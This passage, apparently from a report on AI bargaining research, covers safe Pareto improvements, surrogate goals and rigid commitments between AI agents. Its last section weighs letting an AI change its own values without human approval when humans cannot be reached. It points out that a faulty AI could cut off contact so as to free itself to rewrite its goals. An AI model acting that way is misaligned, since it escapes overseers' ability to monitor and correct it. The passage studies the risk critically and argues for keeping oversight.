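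Agents may also insist on different improvements. In Chicken with the option to concede, player 1 could propose a token game that adds 2 to each of its own payoffs and nothing to player 2's, and player 2 could propose the reverse. Both are safe improvements, and each player prefers its own. If they cannot agree, they play the original game and lose only the improvement. In about 8 per cent of the random games with payments, the players had a real conflict over which improvement to choose.

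A policy that improves on the default may also not be the best one available. A target that could bind itself to refuse every threat, and show this in time, might do better than one with a surrogate goal. According to the agenda, Oesterheld pointed out this gap in the argument. Surrogate goals are more attractive when threateners might not notice the target's refusal policy before they commit, because with a surrogate goal such a mistake doesn't harm anything the target originally valued.

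### Keeping the option open

The Center expects that advanced AI agents will probably use safe Pareto improvements without being told to, but worries that earlier systems or their developers may rule them out by mistake. For example, an AI might bind its successor to demand 60 per cent and fight anyone who refuses, with no fallback. A counterpart willing to renegotiate would have no proposal to match, and the two would fight. The Center plans to test whether current models recommend such commitments. It also warns that training models to avoid these commitments could delay others that would have helped.

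Its other example is a rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed everybody who could give approval, the surviving systems could not adopt surrogate goals to make further conflict less harmful. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when it is impossible to consult humans, and believes this would add very little risk.

There is a good case for keeping the rule without the exception. With the exception, the AI would have to judge whether a change counts as a surrogate goal and whether any human can be reached. If its values were already faulty, people would have most reason to distrust those judgements, and it could free itself to rewrite itself by cutting off contact. A flat ban is easier to monitor, because any unapproved change is a violation. Changes to goals can also lead to further changes that the original agent would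 have strongly opposed, as happened to the paperclip maximiser that joined an alliance. Even a harmless added goal can have side effects. The fine-tuned models, for example, also behaved differently in situations that involved burning money but no threat to burn it.

The ban also rules out less than it seems to. Token games and fallback programs work without any change of values. An agent can respond to surrogate threats as a matter of policy, as the three-step procedure does, while its model stays the same. Developers can also build in a surrogate goal from the start, or approve one in advance, while people are still available to examine it. The ban does remove the chance to adopt a new surrogate goal in an emergency that nobody prepared for. That loss could be serious if changed goals are much easier to prove to others than a policy is. Nobody has yet shown that they are, and developers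 who want to keep the option can do so more safely by deciding on surrogate goals before deployment.
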